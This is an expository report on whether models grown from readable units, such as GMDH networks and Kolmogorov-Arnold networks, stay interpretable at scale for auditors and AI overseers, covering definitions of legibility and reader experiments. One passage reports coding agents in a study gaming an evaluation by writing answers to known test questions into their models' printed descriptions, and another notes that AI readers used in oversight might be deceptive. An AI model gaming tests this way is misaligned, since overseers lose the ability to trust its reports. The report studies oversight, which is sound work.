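# Can models grown from readable parts stay readable at modern scale?

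## The proposal and the argument behind it

Constructive model-building makes a predictive model by adding small pieces, one at a time or layer by layer, fitting both its structure and its coefficients to the data. Each piece, called a unit, may be a polynomial in two inputs, an operator in a formula, or a curve over a single input. In the classic version, the builder keeps a unit only if it improves predictions on held-out data, which is data not used to fit the unit. The oldest such method is the Group Method of Data Handling (GMDH), which the mathematician Alexey Ivakhnenko published in Kyiv in 1968.

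These methods were developed in forecasting and scientific modelling. They interest people who oversee AI systems (auditors, regulators, safety engineers) because a person can read each unit, whereas the deep neural networks behind chatbots and image recognisers have no readable parts. The proposal is to build a model from readable units wherever somebody has to check it, instead of training an opaque network and explaining it afterwards. Such a model might make a decision itself, on a loan or a diagnosis, or it might monitor a larger network and raise an alarm. Segerie and Gédéon, in *Constructability*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argue for a similar idea, in which language models write an AI system as plain code, through small changes that reviewers can inspect one by one. They call their own reasoning "armchair", and much of the wider case is armchair reasoning too. The main doubt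 is whether a model that starts readable stays readable once it has grown large enough to be useful.

### How engineers make a deep network

An engineer first fixes the architecture: how many layers the network has, how many nodes sit in each, and which connect to which. Every node takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. With one hidden layer the network computes

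f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and σ is the nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changes the weights and offsets. The shape of σ stays fixed throughout, a point that *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026), a paper on catastrophe bonds, uses to mark the contrast with networks whose curves are themselves learned.

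The weights start at random. A computer measures the loss L, a number for how wrong the network is on some examples, then works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights together by a small step that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and offsets, ∇L for the list of those sensitivities, and η for the step size. This method is called gradient descent. A training run repeats the step a great many times, and nobody decides at any point what a particular weight is for.

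Most of today's language models are transformers, and engineers build them in the same way. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer turns the tokens into one list of numbers per position, each summarising a token and its context, then uses a final table of weights to turn such a list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training usually minimises the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens), which adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable.

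The result is hard to read, and only partly because of its size. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) gives the standard explanation that networks encode features in overlapping, distributed ways that do not map cleanly onto human concepts. One idea may be spread over many activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input), and one activation may play a part in several ideas. For alignment, this means that people struggle to determine which values a model has learned, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. Tools for explaining a finished network help only partly. A probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations, can show that information is present but, as Madsen and colleagues stress, not that the network uses it.

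### Overfitting, and growth as a remedy

Any flexible model can overfit, meaning that it matches its training data closely, including the noise, and then predicts new data badly. Ivakhnenko's *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (1971) shows how this applies to polynomials. Given N data points, only one polynomial with N terms passes through every point, but infinitely many with more than N terms do. Ivakhnenko rejected these as "too sensitive to changes in the input data". Because they all have zero training error, that measure cannot separate good candidates from bad ones, but error on held-out data can, at least to the extent that the held-out data resemble later data.

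Deep-learning engineers use held-out data too, mostly to compare finished networks or to decide when to stop training. In GMDH, the held-out score, or external criterion, determines which units the model contains.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay. The builder takes two measurements, age (x₁) and blood pressure (x₂), and fits

y = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₁x₂ + a₄x₁² + a₅x₂²

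to half of the records. The best model so far misses by 3.0 days on average on the other half; the quadratic misses by 2.6, so it stays. Another quadratic, in height and room number, lowers the error on the first half but misses by 3.2 days on the second, and the builder throws it out. The outputs of the surviving quadratics become inputs for the next layer, and growth ends when held-out error stops falling. In an example from *Polynomial Neural Networks Learnt to Classify EEG Signals*, which deals with recordings of brain activity, that error falls over three layers and rises at the fourth, so the finished network has three.

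Other families of model share some of these features. The table compares four.

| Family | What is the unit? | What is grown? | What does the selecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMDH | A polynomial in two inputs, usually quadratic | Layers, each built on the survivors of the last | Error on held-out data |
| Sparse polynomial networks | A product of inputs, or a small polynomial in a few of them | A list of terms, or layers of small polynomials | Held-out error in some versions; in others a penalty that drives most coefficients to zero |
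| Symbolic regression | An operator, input or constant in a formula | A whole formula, which a search program alters and recombines | Fit to the data, usually traded against length |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) | A learned one-input curve on a connection | Nothing in the ordinary version | Gradient descent shapes the curves; held-out error selects units only in some variants |

KANs, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, fit the description least well. Their appeal is that their units are readable, since anyone can plot the curve on a connection. But an ordinary KAN is not constructive, because an engineer chooses the layers and the fineness of the curves in advance, and gradient descent then fits all the curves together.

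Several variants move some way towards construction. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) does the opposite of growth, starting with too large a network and pruning it during training. *A Genetic Algorithm-Based Approach for Automated Optimization of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) searches over whole structures by simulated evolution. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) takes a KAN already trained by gradient descent and replaces its curves one at a time with symbols such as sine or exponential, choosing each symbol by the whole network's loss on held-out data. Only *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) is constructive in the full sense. Its method adds one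 unit per round, fits that unit to the remaining error, and stops after 50 units in a row without an improvement in held-out error.

### What overseers want from a readable model

The most obvious need is to find a wrong rule before deployment. *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* expresses the hope that understanding will act as a "filter" that stops dangerous systems. Segerie and Gédéon give a small example, a flower recogniser built from little networks for petals, disks, leaves and stems. By looking at the parts separately, they could see that the petal detector worked on one image and the disk detector did not, so they knew which part to repair.

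Overseers also want to predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) reports an informal definition based solely on prediction, in which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Prediction is most needed when two rules agree on all the available data. Segerie and Gédéon mention a game-playing system that learns "go to the right" when its designers meant "target the coin". If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, both rules produce the same scores, and only someone who can read the learned rule will know what the system will do when the coin moves.

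Another argument for readable models is that people sometimes have to justify a single decision, to a patient or a refused borrower. Attribution methods can estimate how much each input to an opaque model contributed, but Cheon and colleagues object that these estimates only approximate the model. *Explainable GMDH-type neural networks for decision making* makes a similar case for readable networks in medicine, where doctors have to weigh risks when both the patient data and the expert opinions are uncertain.

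Finally, people need to be able to edit the model, removing a bad rule while leaving the rest working. In the flower recogniser, Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal detector with another, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy.

Some of these needs require more reading than others. To trace one decision, an auditor needs the contributions for one input, but to predict behaviour on new inputs, the auditor needs some grasp of the whole model. An auditor may well be able to trace a model's decisions without being able to predict its behaviour.

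### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case for constructive models in oversight runs as follows.

1. Readable units: a person can say what each unit computes.
2. Sound selection: keeping units by their held-out score finds the right ones.
3. Readable assemblies: a large model made of readable units is itself readable.
4. Competitive accuracy: the result predicts as well as a deep network on the tasks overseers care about.

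If all four hold, overseers can have a model they understand without losing any performance. If one fails, the proposal may still have some benefit, but less than promised.

The claim about units looks the safest, since a quadratic in two inputs has six coefficients and anyone can plot it. But it assumes the reader already knows what the inputs mean, as with age or blood pressure. If the inputs are two pixels or two internal activations, the reader has the formula but doesn't know what it describes. *Goal*, a forum exchange about understanding intelligence, centers on this problem. One participant imagines a learned store of statements such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483", in which every link is explicit and no entity has a label, and thinks it would still be hard to interpret. Another replies that even this would be a lot of progress over present neural networks. Both may be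 right. The premise would be defeated by evidence that, on the inputs that matter for oversight, readers describe what a unit does wrongly or cannot describe it at all.

The premise of sound selection would fail if a method kept different units whenever someone changed the random seed or reshuffled the data, while the score barely moved. Sovrano and colleagues found this kind of instability in the usual way of turning a KAN into a formula, which matches a symbol to each curve in isolation. Small changes of set-up often produced different formulas. Judging each symbol by its effect on the whole network gave generally more consistent formulas and cut the median test error across their set-ups by up to 99.8%. This supports held-out selection, though more consistent formulas are not necessarily correct. The premise would also fail if selection passed over units that help only in combination with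 others. Even careful selection cannot distinguish "go to the right" from "target the coin" using held-out data from the same source as the training data, because both will score equally well.

The premise most open to doubt is that an assembly of readable parts is itself readable. Boosted decision trees, a familiar kind of constructive model, count against it. A program adds small trees one at a time, commonly until held-out error stops improving, and a person can read any one of the trees. But nobody can inspect an ensemble of thousands term by term, as Cheon and colleagues observe. Polynomials have a similar problem. Ivakhnenko's model of the British economy stacked six layers of quadratics, which multiply out to a polynomial of degree 64, and *Learning and Generalizing Polynomials in Simulation Metamodeling* (2023) repeats the complaint that networks of this type tend to produce complex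 polynomials even for simple systems. Bagrow and Bongard also concede that larger KANs become hard to interpret.

Segerie and Gédéon are more hopeful. They estimate that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would learn only 10 million, which at ten lines of code per concept comes to 100 million lines, about the size of a desktop operating system. But 20 years contain roughly 10.5 million minutes, so the estimate assumes almost nonstop learning, and it leaves out how the concepts interact. A better reason for hope is that some models with many units can be reduced to a simpler form. Cheon and colleagues can rewrite their fitted model exactly as one-input curves, two-input surfaces and a remainder. Across 35 benchmark tasks, the curves and surfaces accounted for a median of 99.2% of the variation in the model's predictions, so a reader can study those plots and ignore the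 units. Refuting the premise outright would require showing that as units multiply, people with the complete model, in whatever form suits them best, can no longer predict what it will do or find a fault planted in it.

Whether readable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones depends heavily on the task. On tables of data, boosted trees remain the strongest general-purpose method, so they are usually the relevant comparison rather than deep networks. Cheon and colleagues had lower error than the explainable boosting machine, a standard readable model limited to one- and two-input terms, on 21 of the 35 tasks and higher error on 2. They also did better than a tuned boosted-tree program on 7 of 11 tasks with several classes. A persistent accuracy gap on the tasks overseers care about would defeat the premise, and there are signs of one for images and language. The survey *Locate, Steer,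 and Improve* (2026) reports that interpretable-by-design models typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. Segerie and Gédéon's flower recogniser reached 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

Another survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), is more optimistic about recent designs, and Madsen and colleagues give the strongest reason to take that optimism seriously. Their language model, Steerling-8B, passes its predictions through a layer tied to more than 33,000 human-readable concepts, with a separate channel for whatever the concepts miss. It comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But they trained it by gradient descent with a fixed architecture. If results like theirs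 hold up, models can be readable without losing much capability, and overseers will have less reason to grow them unit by unit.

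## What it means to be able to read a model

To test whether a large model built from readable parts is still readable, researchers must first define "readable", and they seldom do. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) reviews work on discovering equations from data and finds that most researchers equate interpretability with sparsity, meaning few terms, usually without stating that definition. Lipton made a similar complaint about machine learning as a whole in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), where he noted that papers declared their models interpretable without further argument.

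### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separates three things people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree contains the patients with high blood pressure. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it always arrives at the same solution.

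The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests these senses, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but this does not always hold. Symbolic regression can produce a formula that anyone can run on a pocket calculator, even though the search relied on random numbers and might not find the same formula again. Conversely, statisticians completely understand how linear regression is fitted, but with 5,000 inputs nobody will work out a prediction by hand.

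Of the three, understanding the training matters least for oversight, and constructive methods make its importance easy to overrate. The builder of a GMDH network can justify every unit by its held-out score, but the score is only the reason the unit was kept. An auditor still has to find out what the finished model does.

### Readable form and readable meaning

Suppose a monitor for a language model computes

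s = 0.9a₁₂ − 1.4a₃₀₇ + 0.6a₁₂a₈₈ − 0.2a₈₈² + 0.1

from three of the model's activations and raises an alarm when s is above zero. A reader can calculate s, and can see that raising a₃₀₇ by one lowers s by 1.4. What the monitor is looking for remains a mystery, because nobody has said what the activations stand for. The formula is simulatable and has a readable form, but it is not decomposable, since Lipton's definition rules out models with anonymous inputs.

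Named inputs make a model easier to read, but a reader who knows what an input means can still misread its weight. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

People can follow a model to some extent without knowing what its inputs mean. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes or no) and a tiny neural network. The data were synthetic, and the inputs had names like a and b. Worksheets guided people through the arithmetic for the regression and the network. Of the 930 people who passed the attention checks, 77% got the tree's answer right, 64% the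 regression's and 60% the network's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer, without providing blanks to redo the calculation. Accuracy stayed at 77% for the tree and 62% for the regression, but fell to 54% for the network, statistically no better than guessing. So people could follow every step of a network's calculation and still not know how a small change to the input would affect the answer.

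A usable definition of legibility therefore has to name the reader, the form in which the reader sees the model, the question and the time allowed. It also needs a control, because readers can often guess well from general knowledge:

legibility = score with the model in view − score of similar readers without it

Asking for the output on one input is a convenient test of whether someone can read a model, but a computer can answer that by running the model. An overseer needs answers about many inputs at once, such as whether any input in a given range can set off the alarm, or which of two versions contains a planted fault.

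### Explanations inside the model and outside it

A model that is its own explanation also differs from an explanation fitted to a finished model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* separates the two with a causal test, which requires the readable parts to be part of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A coefficient in a GMDH unit passes this test, but a simple model fitted to imitate a neural network fails because changing the imitation doesn't affect the network.

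The imitation can also be wrong about the network. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict a small neural network's decisions about wines and mushrooms using linear weights, a decision tree or both, fitted to approximate the network. In one task, people had to change one attribute to flip the network's decision. When the researchers simulated these people with a cognitive model, changes that overshot the explanation's threshold succeeded more often. They infer that the explanations' decision boundary was substantially different from the network's, which would have led even someone who understood the explanation perfectly to make mistakes.

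Readable models can have this problem too. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents design models for tabular data that were meant to be readable by other AI systems. One of the best, HingeEBM, prints a single slope for each input but makes its predictions with a more precise underlying predictor. The printed equation is therefore an after-the-fact explanation, which a readable model was supposed not to need. The same caution applies to the boosted model of Cheon and colleagues, because a reader who studies only its curves and surfaces misses the remainder, which could contain the rare case an overseer is worried about.

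### Four hard cases

A prediction from a linear model with 5,000 inputs takes 5,000 multiplications and as many additions, or about 28 hours by hand at ten seconds per operation. The model therefore fails the test of simulatability, but a reader can still answer some of the most useful questions about it immediately. Calculating the effect of changing one input takes a single multiplication, whatever the values of the other 4,999. An auditor can check whether the model uses postcode by looking up one weight, though the flu example shows the need for care in interpreting what that weight means.

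A polynomial with 10,000 terms lacks this advantage. With 20 inputs, there are 10,626 possible terms of degree four or less, counting the constant, and each input appears in 1,771 of them. To see how changing one input affects the output, a reader has to collect all 1,771 terms, and the answer depends on the other 19 inputs. Each term is readable, and even has a meaning of sorts if the variables are named, but a reader can do very little with the terms one by one.

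A short formula can still be hard to read. Suppose a formula starts with a number between −1 and 1, then squares it, doubles it and subtracts one, ten times over. That is only 30 operations, which a person could do on a calculator in a few minutes. But an input of 0.400 gives 0.913, while 0.401 gives 0.033, and the curve crosses zero 1,024 times between −1 and 1. A person can run the formula on any input but has almost no hope of predicting the result without running it. How legible the formula is also depends on what the reader already knows. A mathematician who recognised it as a Chebyshev polynomial, a standard object in approximation theory, would know its whole shape immediately.

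The last case, a 3,000-line program with good comments, resembles what Segerie and Gédéon hope to build. Nobody holds all of it in mind. But Lipton observes that a decision tree's total size can grow much faster than the number of steps in one prediction, and programs are often similar. A given input may pass through only 200 of the lines, and a reader can follow that path and look up the functions it calls. Deleting the comments doesn't change what the program does, so by the causal test they are explanations from outside. A wrong comment above correct code will mislead a reader just as a bad imitation of a neural network would.

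### Experiments on readers

The best-known experiments on whether visible models help people are discouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four of them, with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. A control group had no model, and the rest used a linear model with either two features or eight, shown either with its weights or as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the models made the same predictions for nearly all of them, so only the presentation differed between the groups that had a model.

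People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with people who saw only a black box. Seeing the simple model did not make people follow it more closely when it was right, though following it would have improved their estimates. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model, which added $350,000 per bathroom, priced it far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

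The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same results. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could see its weights then handled the unusual apartments better than such people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual. The most likely explanation is that the weights distracted people from the apartment. This is evidence against expecting people to notice errors just because they have a readable model, but it is much weaker evidence against relying on an auditor whose whole job is to look for them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a more favourable result, though only as a descriptive trend. People forecasting demand for bicycles made smaller errors on average when they could see the curves of an additive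 model.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Participants applied sets of rules to the meals and medicines of fictional aliens, so that prior knowledge would not help them. The team recruited 900 people for six experiments and excluded all but 367, mostly for failing the practice questions. Each extra line in a rule set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Repeating the same variable in more lines made no reliable difference. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but the longest rule sets had only ten lines, not counting definitions.

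People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out in full inside the rules than when it had its own name and definition, although programmers and mathematicians generally assume the reverse. *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA* (2025), which presents a symbolic-regression program that reuses pieces of formulas, acknowledges that no user study yet supports the intuition that reuse makes formulas easier to understand. The timing result is a particular concern for layered models such as GMDH networks, where every surviving unit is a new, unnamed concept for the next layer to build on.

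Rawshan and colleagues add that no single form suits all data. Across 27,600 trials, linear weights helped people more with the wines, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and decision trees helped more with the mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People found it harder to work out how to reverse a verdict than to predict one, and Lage and colleagues found the same with a comparable task. Rawshan and colleagues leave formulas to future work.

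For formulas the main evidence is still a survey by Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 formulas and collected 2,672 answers from 334 people, many of them presumably at ease with mathematics, since the invitations went to university departments and a mathematics forum. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph. The others asked how it behaves as one variable moves through a range, for instance whether it stays bounded, which is closer to what an overseer needs. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a readability score, in per cent:

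79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5p − 3.4q − 4.5r

Here s is the number of variables, constants and operations, p the number of operations, q the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sine, and r the number of times one of these is nested directly inside another. The formula a × b + c scores 77 and sin(cos(sin(cos x))) scores 49, although both have five symbols. The score explained about half of the variation in the answers. All the formulas were small, at most four levels deep, so the score is no guide to models with hundreds of terms.

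### What the usual counts miss

Since experiments on people are slow and expensive, most researchers count features of the model instead. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) confirms that researchers often use the size of an expression as a proxy for its interpretability. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) lists the common measures, including the number of nodes (every variable, constant and operation), the depth of nesting and the number of operations. Node count is the default in PySR, a popular symbolic-regression program.

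These counts are easy to compute and separate a five-term formula from a 10,000-term one, but they are less useful when two formulas are about the same size. The formula that squares, doubles and subtracts ten times over has 51 nodes, and so does a plain sum of 26 inputs. The first has 30 operations and the second 25. Their depths are also 30 and 25 if the software stores the sum as a chain of two-input additions, though *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* mentions that some programs allow longer additions to avoid penalising linear models. The formulas are nearly equal by all three measures, yet it is much easier to predict how the sum will respond to a change in an input. Counting terms is no more dependable, because the count depends on how the formula is written. The nested formula has 513 terms when multiplied out.

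Plots need other measures, and *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) tests whether properties such as a curve's length and number of visual chunks predict the mental effort of reading an additive model's plots. Even several measures together may not explain much. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), 73 people chose between pairs of solutions to a combinatorial problem. Each of three kinds of complexity made people less likely to choose a solution, but together the measured differences explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices. That experiment measured preference, though, and people may prefer a solution without understanding it better.

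### Who is reading

Most of these experiments tested members of the public, who may be the right readers to test when an explanation is meant for someone refused a loan. Auditors and safety engineers should do better, but *Evolving Explanations* (2026) warns that even fairly small expressions can be hard for experts who lack a strong mathematical background.

Size may make a model harder to read even for an AI system, which can read far more than any person. Singh and colleagues showed GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, the printed text of a fitted model and asked questions such as what it predicts for a given input, or which input would produce a given output. GPT-4o answered 69% correctly for ordinary linear regression, 49% for the explainable boosting machine and 17% for TabPFN, a neural network for tables that predicted best of all the standard methods. Scores were low for models whose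 printed text grows with the data, so length made reading harder for GPT-4o too. Current systems can presumably manage much longer texts, but how much longer is unknown.

Relying on an AI reader also means trusting that its answers come from reading the model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only the category names, with no explanations or examples. The classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so always giving the correct category would have scored 50%. Adding explanations changed little, apparently because the language models were mostly solving the classification task themselves. When the researchers hid the category names, a sham explanation that only revealed those names beat every real one. Tests of AI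 readers therefore need a control group and many cases in which the model under study is wrong.

The text may be rigged. Some of the coding agents in Singh and colleagues' study wrote answers to the known test questions into their models' printed descriptions. The researchers discovered this because those models did much worse on questions the agents had not seen. The reader may also be dishonest. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for learning about AI systems by conversing with them, but accept that this is less suitable for high-stakes safety work if the system might be deceptive.

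Overseers don't have to trust an AI reader as much if they ask it for statements they can check. *Evolving Explanations* does this for formulas by translating a language model's verbal explanation back into a formula and comparing that formula with the original. Overseers can test broader statements against the model itself. If an AI reader reports that a credit model never refuses anyone earning over £80,000, a program can generate applicants above that income and check whether the model refuses any of them. A single refusal would disprove the report, though finding none would not prove it.

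## Growing a model by held-out selection: the Group Method of Data Handling

GMDH selects units on held-out data at every layer, so it is a good test of whether such selection finds the right units. This matters to anyone who plans to read the units. If a method keeps a unit because of luck on a handful of records, an auditor who studies that unit learns only about chance patterns in those records.

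Ivakhnenko introduced the method in 1968 as "a rival of the method of stochastic approximation", in the words of the paper's title as listed in Stepashko's *Developments and Prospects of GMDH-Based Inductive Modeling* (2018). Stochastic approximation adjusts a model's numbers in small steps as examples arrive, and it is closely related to the gradient descent that trains today's networks. Ivakhnenko based his alternative on plant breeding. A breeder sows many seeds, keeps the best plants, crosses them and sows again. A good result takes several generations, but after too many the plants degenerate. Ivakhnenko expected polynomials to behave the same way.

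### The algorithm

In principle, a modeller could describe almost any smooth relationship between inputs and an output with the Kolmogorov-Gabor polynomial:

y = a₀ + Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The difficulty is the number of coefficients. With 14 inputs and terms up to degree four there are 3,060 of them, and least squares needs at least that many records to determine them all. In his best-known example, Ivakhnenko had 13 records. GMDH avoids the problem by never fitting the whole polynomial at once. The general procedure behind the earlier hospital example is:

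1. Split the records into a part A for fitting and a part B for scoring, often about half each.
2. Fit a six-coefficient quadratic to every pair of inputs on part A, by least squares. With m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Score each quadratic on part B, keep the best F and discard the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the survivors' outputs to make the next layer.
5. Stop when the best score in a new layer is worse than the best in the layer before. The model is the best unit of that earlier layer, together with all the units that feed it.

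Least squares finds the six coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on part A. The exact solution is a = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where each row of X holds 1, xᵢ, xⱼ, xᵢxⱼ, xᵢ² and xⱼ² for one record. The computer solves for only six unknowns at a time, however large the network grows. There are no random starting weights, so the same data, split and settings always produce the same network.

Anastasakis and Mort (2001), in *The Development of Self-Organization Techniques in Modelling*, credit Ivakhnenko with proving that layers of quadratics can reconstruct the full polynomial. The layers can produce its terms, but not with arbitrary coefficients. In one of Ivakhnenko's examples, with four inputs that can only be −1 or +1, the full polynomial has 16 terms. Three small units with four coefficients each generate all 16 terms, but the coefficients of those terms all depend on just 12 numbers.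 Ivakhnenko acknowledged that this might restrict the coefficients.

The builder also has to choose F, the number of units to keep in each layer. In *Neural-Network Techniques for Visual Mining Clinical Electroencephalograms*, Schetinin, Schult and Brazhnikov repeat the advice to set F to 40% of the number of candidates in the first layer. Keeping more units lowers the risk of discarding a useful one, but each extra unit adds new pairs to the next layer.

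### Two ways to score a unit

The usual external criterion is the regularity criterion, which measures error on part B:

Δ² = Σ (yₖ − ŷₖᴬ)² / Σ yₖ²  (sums over the records in B)

Here ŷₖᴬ is the prediction for record k by a unit fitted on part A. The denominator only rescales the score, and some versions leave it out.

The consistency criterion, also known as minimum bias, involves fitting the same unit twice, once on each part, and comparing the two sets of predictions over all the records:

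b² = Σ (ŷₖᴬ − ŷₖᴮ)² / Σ yₖ²  (sums over the records in A and B)

Schetinin and Kostunin explain the reasoning in *Self-Organization of the Neuron Collective of Optimal Complexity*. If a function truly describes the data, it should not matter which part the builder used to find it. They use absolute differences instead of squares.

Consistency is closer to what a reader wants, because it measures whether other records would have led to the same unit. But it doesn't measure accuracy, so a unit that predicts zero for every record is perfectly consistent but useless. *The Review of Problems Solvable by Algorithms of the Group Method* (Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko, 1995) describes a milder form of this problem, where many models reach a score of zero when the data contain little noise. One solution it suggests is to add the regularity criterion with a small weight.

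### The deep networks of 1971

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2015 survey of deep learning credits Ivakhnenko's 1971 paper with an eight-layer network, decades before deep networks became common. Ivakhnenko fitted the layers one at a time, whereas engineers today train them together. The finished model in the paper's main example, the British economy, kept only six layers. Ivakhnenko presumably added the other two after held-out error had reached its minimum, then discarded them.

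The British model started from 14 inputs, which make 91 pairs, and kept the best 14 units in each layer. Ivakhnenko fitted the quadratics to the ten data points with the most variation and scored them on the three with the least, which probably made the test easier. He reported an error of 2.71% on those three points, which the computer had already used to choose among 546 quadratics. He still considered the error "already extremely low" on the grounds that it came from a separate testing set.

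The paper contains one fairer test, a prediction of an economic index for 1969, a year not used in fitting or selection. The index was based on income from employment and company surpluses. Ivakhnenko first fitted a cubic curve to its trend and then used the network to correct the curve. The network's prediction was 0.6978 and the true value was 0.691. The trend alone gave 0.6857, which was closer, even though the network also had the actual 1969 values of its five policy inputs. One year proves little, but this result doesn't support the figure of 2.71%.

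The model was also less readable than it looked. According to a footnote, the 1969 prediction requires coefficients accurate to at least 15 decimal places, but the paper gives only six, so a reader could not have reproduced the prediction from the published equations. One likely reason for needing such precision is that the units that survived a layer were nearly identical, so later units depended on tiny differences between them. Anastasakis and Mort list such strong correlations between units as a known problem with layered GMDH and describe several attempts to fix it.

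### How selection can lose half the answer

Suppose that y = x₁x₂ + x₃, where the three inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The product x₁x₂ also has variance one and is uncorrelated with x₃, so y has variance 2. Suppose too that there are enough records for least squares to find the best coefficients exactly. The first layer then has three candidates:

| Pair | Best quadratic | What it misses | Variance left |
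|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | x₁x₂ | x₃ | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | 1 |

The pair x₁, x₃ cannot capture any of the product, because x₂ is equally likely to raise or lower it, whatever x₁ is. So all three candidates tie. If the builder keeps the unit for x₁x₂ and either of the others, a second-layer unit can add their outputs and leave no error.

But if the builder keeps two units and the tie is broken the other way, both units equal x₃. Every later layer then receives only x₃, and no function of x₃ helps to predict x₁x₂. Growth stops with half of the variance unexplained, and the builder cannot tell from the held-out scores that a perfect model was available.

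Irrelevant inputs make this more likely. With ten inputs there are 45 pairs. Nine of them include x₃ and produce the same unit, only one produces x₁x₂, and the other 35 are useless. On a real held-out set the ties break by chance, but the nine copies of x₃ rank together because they make almost the same errors. The unit for x₁x₂ will usually come either first or tenth, depending on whether x₃ or x₁x₂ happened to vary less in those records. Keeping nine units is therefore hardly safer than keeping two.

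With limited data, x₁ and x₂ are not entirely lost. Small coefficients that arise by chance carry traces of them into the surviving units. Later layers can magnify these traces, but only with very large coefficients that would be hard to read or trust.

Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko accept that the layered method may miss some models, and call the result "multilayerness error". Some versions of GMDH avoid it in this example by calculating the remainder after each layer. Once the builder has subtracted x₃, a quadratic in x₁ and x₂ fits the remainder perfectly. The boosting method of Cheon and colleagues works similarly. Even this approach fails if no pair of inputs carries any signal, as with a product of three independent inputs.

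Another solution is to try every combination of terms. Anastasakis and Mort report that this exhaustive version of GMDH could handle about 18 terms at first and 23 to 25 later. Twenty-five terms allow more than 33 million combinations.

### A grown network in print

Schetinin and colleagues published every equation of two networks that they grew from recordings of brain activity (EEGs). Their units have four coefficients, because they leave out the squares. The smaller network distinguishes a recording of a patient with Alzheimer's disease from one of a healthy person, using four of 76 available measurements:

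y₁ = 0.6965 + 0.3916x₁₁ + 0.2484x₆₉ − 0.2312x₁₁x₆₉

y₂ = 0.3863 + 0.5648y₁ + 0.5418x₇₃ − 0.4847y₁x₇₃

y₃ = 0.1914 + 0.7763y₂ + 0.2378x₇₆ − 0.2042y₂x₇₆

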